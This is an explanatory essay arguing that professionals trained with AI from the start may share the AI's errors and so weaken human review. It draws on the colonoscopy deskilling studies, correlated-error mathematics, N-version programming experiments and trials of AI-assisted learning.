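# Experts trained with AI from the start and the loss of an independent baseline

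## What an independent baseline is and who is now trained with AI

Organisations that use AI for serious work commonly ask a human reviewer to accept, correct or reject its output. The check is most useful when the reviewer can reach a view of the case without the system and then compare that view with the system's output. An independent baseline is human judgment formed without the AI under review, and it may come from one person or from a group who trained without AI. Before ChatGPT brought large language models to the public in 2022, most professionals had such judgment because they had learned their field without these tools, but today's students may not have it.

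A medical student might have an AI tool open from the first week on the wards. When a patient comes in with chest pain, the tool writes a differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms), and the student reads it before trying to write one. This happens with every patient for years. A hospital then asks the newly qualified doctor to approve the lists that a similar tool writes. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes the training part of this example: a trainee for whom AI always goes first moves "from creating to comparing" and gets no practice at creating.

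The problem appears when the list of options is incomplete. Vikram Palit, a paediatrician in Sydney whose cases appear in The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma*, describes an AI tool that offered three ways of dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic, for a child with impaired kidneys. Each was defensible for some patient. To a junior doctor this looks like a choice of three, but an experienced one would have called the infectious diseases team, which was not on the list. Palit also describes a student who named the right diagnosis but could not suggest any other when asked what else it could be. These are one doctor's anecdotes, but they show what the reviewer in the example would lack, which is the ability to think of options that are not on the list and so notice that they are missing.

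### One reviewer, a population and a record

People use "baseline" to mean at least three things: one reviewer's unaided judgment, a population that trained without AI, and the record of how people judged before AI. These disappear at different times, so it helps to distinguish them.

Unaided judgment is what a person concludes about a case without seeing any AI output on it. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first loses unaided judgment on that case, but can regain it on the next by judging first, if they have the skill. Long before language models, teachers of electrocardiogram reading had students judge first. Tony Girgis, a general practitioner quoted in The Medical Republic, recalls that they folded over the strip with the machine's interpretation until the student had committed to one. Finding out whether a person has the skill requires an unaided test, meaning a test with no AI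 available, which separates what the person has learned from what they can do with the tool.

A population that trained without AI can supply many such judgments, and its members formed their habits of thought without the system under review. It gains no new members unless some school deliberately trains them. The AI-trained cohort consists of people who learned a field with AI available from the start. Someone who qualified at 25 in 2022 will turn 65 in 2062, so the older population could last for decades, but the number of members whose judgment is still independent will probably fall much sooner because they use AI too. The Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* reports that more than 80% of US physicians told the American Medical Association in 2026 that they use AI in their work, over twice the share in 2023.

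The record includes old exam results, detection rates and diagnoses that a later biopsy confirmed or refuted. Using AI doesn't erase this record, but the record stops growing and becomes more outdated as equipment, treatments and patients change. Researchers can use it to check how often doctors found a polyp in 2021, but doctors can't use it to get a second opinion on a new patient.

Independence matters because the more two judges' errors are correlated, the less the second judge adds. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases, beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance.

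### Losing a skill, never forming it, and learning it wrong

A person's unaided judgment can fail in three ways, whose names come from medicine. Deskilling is losing a skill one already had. Never-skilling is failing to form a skill because AI did the work through which people normally learn it. Mis-skilling is learning an AI's error or bias as if it were correct. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) credits these categories to the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, and HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) reproduces Berzin's short version from The Lancet in October 2025.

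A deskilled doctor and a never-skilled one may get the same poor score on a single unaided test, but Greengrass predicts that only the deskilled doctor would recover quickly with practice. Memory research supports this prediction, since it finds that people relearn forgotten material, even material they can no longer recall or recognise, faster than they learn new material. Nobody has yet tested this for skills that AI took over. Greengrass also points out that seniority does not protect against never-skilling. A consultant with thirty years' experience is still a novice at a condition they have never encountered, and remains one if AI supplies the answer the first time it comes up.

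Mis-skilling is arguably the worst of the three problems for a reviewer to have. A deskilled or never-skilled reviewer might notice being stuck, but a mis-skilled one can confidently repeat the AI's mistake even when working without it. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) gives the examples of students absorbing diagnostic associations biased by race or gender and reproducing AI errors in their own reasoning. Such a judgment is made without AI but isn't independent of it. Comparing it with the AI's output would only show that the two agree, so finding the mistake requires a correct answer from another source.

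### The Polish endoscopists had a skill to lose

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors much further into their careers than the student above. In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that flags possible polyps during a colonoscopy. After that, whether a doctor had the tool depended on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares records of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

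Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the result in detail. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

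This was an observational before-and-after study, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. As Zhou notes, Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects detection a good deal, and they had too few colonoscopies to analyse each doctor separately. It is also unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The patients differed between the two periods, but the later group had more men (45% against 38%), who were more likely to have adenomas, and that difference would tend to raise detection. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062). According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Those centres may have had more skill to lose, but regression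 to the mean would produce the same pattern. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, seems about right to treat before-and-after comparisons like this one as a source of hypotheses.

Newer evidence points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) This study measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

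| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. The comparison is rough, because the studies measured different outcomes and the Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had lost it altogether. The result for the inexperienced group is also less reliable than its totals suggest, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*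 (2026), a letter in the journal Endoscopy, describes a third study, from Japan, which found that detection without the tool kept improving over three years. Together, the colonoscopy studies leave open whether the tool deskills anyone.

None of these studies directly addresses students who train with AI. Everyone in the Polish and Norwegian studies had worked without AI before using it. Even the "inexperienced" Norwegians had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study began, and the researchers could measure their performance without AI first. This study design can't be used for doctors who train with AI from their first procedure, because they have no earlier period of work without it to measure.

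In 44 randomised trials, doctors with AI detection found adenomas in 44.7% of patients and doctors without it in 36.7%. Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that some doctors in the comparison groups had already used such tools and become worse without them, in which case part of the gap would reflect their decline. Zhou fairly objects that this is hard to support without knowing who in each trial had used AI before. The question gets harder to settle each year, as doctors with no exposure become scarcer.

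### From control rooms to medical schools

The worry about later generations is over forty years old. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to monitor them and step in when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators need a good knowledge of the process to respond to unusual situations, and that they develop this knowledge by using it and getting feedback on the results. Classroom teaching without practice would not be a substitute. An experienced operator who only monitors therefore slowly becomes an inexperienced one, a process also called deskilling.

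The monitors of the early 1980s were mostly former manual operators, and Bainbridge noted some concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have." Those later operators would be a case of never-skilling. A good record of human oversight today may likewise be due to the previous training system, since the reviewers who catch an AI's errors learned their field before it existed.

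Bainbridge saw a second difficulty that would remain even if operators kept their skills. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. This is no longer hypothetical in medicine. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) cites a Harvard-led study in which an OpenAI model, o1-preview, matched or outperformed doctors on demanding diagnostic tests. A weaker judge can catch a stronger one's mistakes only where the two go wrong on different cases. So as the AI improves, a reviewer's value depends more on independence from the AI and less on overall accuracy.

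Ke, Jin, Ong and colleagues applied the argument to medical schools in *AI-Induced Never-Skilling in Medical Education*, a 2026 Perspective in Nature Medicine. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, summarises the three processes they propose. In competency acquisition failure, AI supplies the answers, so the student never develops the reasoning needed to produce them. A learner with a calibration deficit cannot tell when to trust an output and when to verify it. Metacognitive erosion is the loss of the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and recognise uncertainty. A reviewer needs all three abilities that these processes impair, and much of the job is deciding when to trust an output and when to verify it.

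The case rests mainly on research about learning in general. As Quinn recounts, Ke and colleagues draw on findings such as desirable difficulties, where practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting learning. They care about whether students meet an answer-giving AI, which supplies the solution, or a hint-giving tutor, which makes the learner produce it, and at what stage of training. They do not regard AI as harmful in itself.

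The direct evidence is thin. Monnerat's main caveat in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* is that causal evidence from clinical trainees is still lacking, and the paper calls never-skilling a risk model and a research agenda. The early signals that Ke and colleagues cite come from outside the clinic, including learning trials with students in other fields. They argue for acting before anyone has proved harm, because never-skilling may be hard to detect or reverse once it has spread through a whole cohort. They have a point, since examiners who rank students against their classmates would not notice if the entire year lacked a skill. But unaided tests would reveal the problem, and schools that kept their exam results from before 2022 can compare new results with them.

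The loss of an older skill can turn out to matter little. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner interviewed, once worried that younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, "they don't need to open the belly", because the newer techniques came to handle many of the complications as well. This precedent is a poor guide to reviewing AI, because a doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis checks it with the same skill that the AI replaced, whereas keyhole surgeons do not use open surgery to check whether their instruments are accurate. The precedent would apply if AI became reliable enough to need no checking, in which case there would be no reviewers to train.

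### How many people learn this way

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects the largest counts, which come from Anthropic, the company behind the AI assistant Claude. Coursework makes up roughly one in eight conversations with Claude. In a separate analysis of 574,740 student conversations, Anthropic classed about 47% as "Direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. Anthropic also sorted the conversations by the kind of thinking that students handed over. Creating something new accounted for 39.8% and analysing for 30.2%, both far more than simpler work such as recall.

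These are shares of conversations on one company's product, so they don't measure what proportion of students use AI or how often. A "Direct" request may also be harmless, such as asking for a reading list to be alphabetized. The ranking is more informative than the totals. Earlier tools such as calculators took over the lower-level steps, and teachers responded by moving students on to the higher ones. Those higher steps include analysis, which is most of what a reviewer does.

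The figures for medicine are patchier. According to AAMC, a reported 65% of doctors have used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from medical journals. AAMC says many medical students use it too, but gives no number. Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia School of Medicine, told AAMC that over the past two years students with a question in class have begun going straight to ChatGPT, OpenEvidence or Google's AI summary. In a multinational survey of 508 dental students that Quinn cites, 67.4% were familiar with general AI tools but only 34.7% understood the uses of AI in dentistry. In another survey, of dental students and dentists, 3% named formal university education as their main source of knowledge about AI, while 64.7% relied on social media. Many learners seem to be picking up these tools without a teacher who could tell them when not to use them.

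Counts for junior staff are harder to find. The physician surveys group residents with doctors who qualified decades ago, which hides any difference between them. The available evidence is mostly about people's worries. In a survey of US health workers that Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. One clinician in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study on the computer reading of electrocardiograms, spoke of worries about juniors "born into that system".

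Even complete usage figures would not show whether a student could have produced an essay or diagnosis alone, because conversation logs record what the student produced with AI's help. None of the studies of general-purpose assistants that Fan reviewed linked people's conversations to their own later performance without AI at any meaningful scale.

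## How much a second check loses when reviewer and AI share errors

Suppose a hospital puts 10,000 cases through an AI system that gets 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer judges every case unaided before seeing the AI's answer. If only the AI is wrong, the two answers differ and the hospital has a chance to find the mistake. If both are wrong, the mistake can go through. How often both are wrong depends on the AI's error rate, a, the reviewer's error rate, b, and the correlation between their errors, ρ.

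### The chance that both are wrong

Let A be 1 on every case the AI gets wrong and 0 on every other case, and let B do the same for the reviewer. The product AB is 1 only where both are wrong, so its average over all cases is the chance that both are wrong. The covariance of A and B is the average of AB minus the product of their separate averages, which are simply a and b. The chance that both are wrong is therefore ab plus the covariance, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use this form for pairs of computer programs. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Something that is 1 with frequency a and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)), so:

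P(both wrong) = ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the excess overlap, which is zero when ρ is zero. The square root converts ρ into a share of cases and shrinks as either judge's errors become rare.

Here is what the formula gives for three reviewers of the same AI, which makes 500 errors in the 10,000 cases.

| Reviewer's error rate | ρ | Cases where both are wrong | AI errors caught | Reviewer wrong, AI right |
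|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 50 (0.5%) | 450 (90%) | 950 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 246 (2.5%) | 254 (51%) | 754 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 234 (2.3%) | 266 (53%) | 166 |

The first two reviewers would get the same score on an unaided test, since each is wrong on 10% of cases overall. But the second is wrong on 49% of the cases the AI gets wrong and about 8% of the rest, so that reviewer catches only about half of the AI's errors.

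The third reviewer makes less than half as many mistakes as the first but lets through nearly five times as many AI errors. To match the first reviewer's 50, the third would need a ρ of about 0.07 or less. So a medical school could adopt AI teaching, see its students' unaided exam results improve, and still produce worse reviewers. Whether that happens depends on how far ρ rises, which can't be inferred from ordinary exam scores.

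### Why ρ needs the error rates beside it

Correlations can run from −1 to 1, but ρ usually has a narrower range. The AI and the reviewer can't both be wrong more often than the AI is wrong. When a is 5% and b is 10%, this caps ρ at about 0.69, where the reviewer misses every AI error. They also can't both be wrong in fewer than zero cases, so ρ can't go below about −0.08.

Statisticians call this correlation the phi coefficient when both quantities are yes-or-no. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) criticizes phi mainly for these shifting limits and concludes that it is not a particularly useful measure. That seems too harsh here, because the formula above needs the covariance, and ρ is just the covariance rescaled. The complaint does apply to comparisons of ρ across different AI systems. Suppose the AI improves until it is wrong on only 1% of cases, while b stays at 10% and ρ at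 0.3. The cap on ρ is now 0.30, so the reviewer who used to catch half of the AI's errors catches almost none of them. This isn't a forecast, since there is no particular reason to expect ρ to stay fixed as an AI improves. But because a ρ of 0.3 might describe a mediocre check or a nearly useless one, the share of AI errors that the reviewer catches is a safer number to report.

### What the formula leaves out

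"Caught" in the table means only that the reviewer disagrees with the AI on a case the AI got wrong. Reviewers also disagree when they are wrong and the AI is right, and the last column counts these false alarms. The first reviewer raises 950 of them, about two for every real catch, so an independent reviewer is only worth having if someone then finds out who is right, perhaps by ordering a test or asking a specialist. If the hospital instead takes the reviewer's answer every time, the final error rate is b, whatever ρ is. With the first two reviewers that would be 10%, twice the error rate of the AI alone.

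Judging a check only by the errors it misses also produces misleading rankings. An independent reviewer who was wrong on 46% of cases would let through about as many AI errors as the third reviewer in the table, but would also raise a false alarm on roughly 44% of all cases. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the same joint-miss approach to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They point out that an auditor can catch every error by flagging everything, so they ask for the false-flag rate alongside the detection rate.

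A single ρ can also hide a difference between false alarms and misses. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares two programs that flag AI-written text. Both programs wrongly flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages written by people, against 5,422 expected by chance, so their false alarms were essentially independent. But their misses on AI-written text had a correlation of 0.27. If a hospital found that a reviewer and an AI reported nonexistent tumours independently, it could wrongly assume that they also missed real ones independently.

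The formula can overstate how many errors get through, because it counts every case in which both judges are wrong, even if their answers differ. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and the reviewer diagnoses heart failure, the reviewer will notice the disagreement, even if the patient actually has a clot in the lung. Two wrong answers must match when only two answers are possible, but a diagnosis can have dozens. In that case the formula gives an upper limit on the errors that no disagreement reveals, and the more often the AI and the reviewer pick the same wrong answer, the closer the actual number is to that limit.

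The calculation is too optimistic about reviewers who see the AI's answer first, because b and ρ both describe unaided judgment. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites research on crowds in which merely seeing other people's predictions made opinions less diverse. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may therefore contribute much less than a low ρ on an unaided test suggests.

### Adding reviewers who trained the same way

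A hospital worried about one reviewer's blind spots might hire ten reviewers. If all ten learned from the same teachers or the same software, their errors will overlap, and they will provide a weaker check than ten independent reviewers would.

Suppose n reviewers each have error rate b, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ (now a correlation between reviewers, where before it was between a reviewer and the AI). The share of the panel that is wrong varies from case to case with variance b(1−b)/n × [1+(n−1)ρ]. For independent reviewers the bracket would be 1. The effective number of reviewers is the size of an independent panel with the same variance, which works out as:

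effective number = n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

Survey statisticians devised this correction for samples whose members resemble each other, such as households on one street. Ten reviewers count as about 3.6 independent ones at a ρ of 0.2 and about 1.3 at a ρ of 0.77. Hiring more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five at a ρ of 0.2. Even a hundred reviewers count as only 4.8 at that ρ.

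Both values of ρ come from Spiro. The higher one is the average error correlation among three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations are between errors in stated probabilities, so they are only a rough guide for judgments that are simply right or wrong. Reviewers who had all learned from one AI system would presumably fall between the human forecasters and the AI models. Even a small increase in ρ matters, because the number of effective opinions falls fastest when ρ is low. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 takes ten reviewers from 5.3 effective opinions to 2.7.

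Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable, but it suggests that people's judgments are also far from independent.

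The effective number measures how well a panel's errors average out, not how often all its reviewers miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two hypothetical panels in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.44. In the first panel, there are some faults that no reviewer can detect, and nine reviewers together miss 4.6% of all faults. In the second, faults range smoothly from easy to hard, and nine reviewers together miss only 0.9%. Tests on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish these panels, so researchers would need to give the same cases to at least three people. Mis-skilling would tend to produce the first kind of panel, because if a whole cohort has learned an error as correct, adding more reviewers from that cohort will not catch it.

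### Programmers who never spoke and made the same mistakes

Reviewers who train separately and without AI may still share errors. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Under a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail together is tiny.

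*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone but could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it joined the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th version.

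Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so habits picked up on one campus probably don't explain them. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had several of these faults.

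The faults themselves suggest why. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The specification was clear on both points. Competent people tend to make such mistakes about geometry and arithmetic, and working alone did not prevent them.

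Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI tools in place of the students, and got a similar result. They collected 48 working programs from five coding tools in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Programs in different languages also failed together. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Many of the programs drew the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

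Additional opinions still helped in both experiments. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios did worse than some single programs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting removed the mistakes that individual programs made alone and left the ones they shared.

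### Why some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), working at NASA, built a model in which programs fail together even though their authors have had no influence on each other at all. It carries over directly to reviewers. Call θ(x) the difficulty of case x, meaning the share of all the reviewers a school might produce who would get that case wrong. Pick two of these reviewers at random. On any particular case they err independently, so the chance that both are wrong is θ(x)². The chance over all cases is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance:

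average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the chance that both reviewers would err if their errors were independent. The overlap beyond chance therefore equals the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. When the first reviewer makes a mistake, the case is more likely to be a hard one, so the second reviewer is more likely to make a mistake too.

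Suppose a school's reviewers are wrong on 2.5% of ordinary cases and 40% of hard ones, and one case in five is hard. Their overall error rate is 10%. If their errors were independent, two reviewers would both be wrong on 1% of cases. Because both are more likely to err on hard cases, they are both wrong on 3.25%, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.25, even if the two have never met.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to people who use different methods, each with its own set of hard cases. The extra overlap in their errors is the covariance between how hard a case is under one method and how hard it is under the other. If the second reviewer comes from a different school with the same overall accuracy, how much the second check loses depends on how many hard cases the two schools share.

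| Hard cases the schools share | Both reviewers wrong | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.25% | 0.25 |
| Half | 1.84% | 0.09 |
| None | 0.44% | −0.06 |

In the last row, the pair does better than independent reviewers would because each is reliable where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could count on this in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment with deliberately planted faults, but the later review calls that experiment rather contrived. They found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson programs. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a second method can differ from the first and still not be worth using if the people who follow it make too many mistakes. To find out how much two people's errors overlap, someone has to give them the same cases and count the errors they share, because a description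 of their training can't show this.

A doctor who trained before ChatGPT and a language model learned medicine in very different ways, so the Littlewood–Miller model describes them better than the Eckhardt–Lee model. Some cases are still hard for both, such as a blurred scan or a rare disease with common symptoms, so their ρ probably starts above zero. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), ρ was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and single AI models judging whether images were fake. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a human reviewer's errors are correlated with an AI's only because the same cases are hard for both, since a person shares none of the AI's components. That assumption is reasonable for a doctor who trained before ChatGPT, but it is much less obviously true of one who learned medicine from a similar model and may have picked up some of its mistakes.

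Reviewers who trained without AI also share errors with it, so finding shared errors among AI-trained reviewers would prove little. The important question is how much training with AI raises ρ, the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the AI's. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases and the reviewer on 10%, the reviewer misses about 13 more of every 100 AI errors for each 0.1 increase in ρ. The share caught falls from 51% at a ρ of 0.3 to 38% at 0.4 and 25% at 0.5. To measure that increase, researchers need unaided judgments on the same cases from both groups, which they can get only while there are still people who trained without AI.

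## What learners fail to acquire when AI gives them the answer

A reviewer's own error rate, b in the formula above, depends on practice, much of which consists of making mistakes and finding out why. An AI that gives the answer takes away many of the chances to do that. In the main trials so far, people who practised with such an AI did better while they had it, then did the same as or worse than others once it was gone. The trials are short, and the reasons for the loss are less certain than the loss itself.

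### From a failed attempt to a stored pattern

Programming is a good example because the computer reports many mistakes as soon as they happen. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked developers to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. The developers used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. To pause the timer between seconds, a developer calls a "sleep" function and must put "await" before the call. Without "await", Python prepares the function but never runs it.

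Suppose a developer who is new to Trio attempts to write a timer and leaves out the word `await`. The error shows up when the timer races through its seconds without pausing and Python warns that something "was never awaited". To diagnose it, the developer has to connect the warning with the missing pause and work out that the sleep function never ran. The correction is to add `await` and run the program again, which also shows whether the diagnosis was right. The developer now has a stored pattern that links the symptom to its cause, and can use it on other people's code as well.

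How much of this an AI removes depends on when the developer turns to it.

| Step | No AI | AI writes the code | AI fixes the developer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Developer | AI | Developer |
| Error | Developer sees it | Usually none to see | Developer sees it |
| Diagnosis | Developer | Nobody | AI |
| Correction | Developer | Nobody | AI |
| Stored pattern | Which symptom goes with which cause | What working code looks like | That the AI can clear this warning |

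A developer who lets the AI write everything still learns something from seeing working code. But a reviewer has to notice when the word is missing, often in code that nobody has run yet, and this developer has never seen what happens then. Asking the AI why the word is there would restore part of the diagnosis. A tutor that gives hints would leave both the diagnosis and the correction to the learner.

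No trial has measured these five steps separately, so the sequence is a hypothesis about how the loss happens. It predicts that people who practise with an AI that gives them the answer will be weakest at finding errors.

### Good practice scores can hide poor learning

Fan, following the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, distinguishes performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is the change that remains after a delay and under new conditions. Either can improve without the other. A student who copies correct answers performs very well but may learn nothing. Someone who struggles through half the problems may remember the method for years despite a bad score.

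The desirable difficulties that Ke and colleagues cite come from Bjork's research. Recalling a method, checking one's work and correcting mistakes all slow practice down, but the learner will later have to do them without help. Someone who practises with the answer in view mostly practises reading it. Each step looks sensible, so the learner never finds out that they could not have produced it.

Difficulty only helps if the learner can get through it. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which Alsaiari and colleagues compared kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times higher when the AI gave them specific directions than when it only prompted them to reflect. Novices often could not act on the prompts. Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma, and *AI Assistants Overassist*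 (2026) treats it as a central problem for the field. A general-purpose chatbot usually gives the answer, because it rarely refuses a request.

### Students who copied wrong answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two kinds of AI help on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In every session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with their notes and textbook, with a plain chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4 ("GPT Base"), or with a version called GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's prompt included the correct solution, the mistakes students commonly make, and an instruction to give hints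 but never the full answer.

In the practice sessions, the classes without AI scored 28 out of 100. The GPT Base classes scored 14 points higher (48%), and the GPT Tutor classes scored 36 points higher (127%). On the exam, the classes without AI scored 32. The GPT Base classes scored 5.4 points lower, which is the 17% fall that people usually quote, and the GPT Tutor classes scored 0.4 points lower, which is no detectable difference. Given the margin of error, GPT Tutor could have lowered exam scores by up to about 3 points or raised them by up to about 2, so the 36-point gain in practice came with little or no extra learning.

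GPT Base was also a poor mathematician. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The students might therefore have done worse because they learned wrong methods from it, which would be mis-skilling. To check, the researchers looked at the problems where GPT Base most often reasoned wrongly. Students' practice scores on those problems fell steeply, but there was no evidence that they did any worse on the matching exam problems. GPT Base's slips in arithmetic cost them about as many practice marks as its faulty reasoning did, although the slips should have been easier to catch. Both results suggest that the students were copying answers without working through them. (The arithmetic slips may have done some harm in the exam too, but that estimate is too uncertain to settle it.)

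For anyone training reviewers, the students' copying is more worrying than their exam scores. The tool was wrong about half the time and practice counted towards their grades, so they had plenty of errors to find and a reason to find them, yet they seem to have copied many of them. The researchers could not tell whether the students were unable to spot the errors or unwilling to make the effort. Either way, seeing an AI's mistakes doesn't give learners practice at catching them if they haven't attempted the problem themselves, because they have nothing to compare the answer with.

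Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the right solution. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these differences, though the problem-by-problem comparison makes GPT Base's errors an unlikely main cause. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar split between assisted and unaided work in a later experiment on mathematical proofs. Students with earlier access to AI earned higher homework scores but showed no clear advantage on new exam problems of the same type.

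### Developers who met fewer errors

The Trio experiment came closer to testing a reviewer's skills. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers, most of them junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio. All of them had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging (finding out why code fails), reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code, partly because they expect it to matter less as AI does more of it.

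Anthropic reports that in research conducted there, developers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, then, using AI considerably reduced developers' understanding and saved them little or no time.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code, as the sequence of steps would suggest. Both groups had read working code, but the developers without AI had spent more time with broken code. Half of them met at least three errors during the tasks, while the median in the AI group was one. Ten of the 12 people who finished without meeting any errors were in the AI group. The group without AI also saw many more errors specific to Trio, including the missing "await", and the quiz tested the concepts behind them.

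The overall gap is better supported than the breakdown by question type, which Shen and Tamkin had not planned. With 14 questions and 26 people in each group, chance could easily change the order of the question types.

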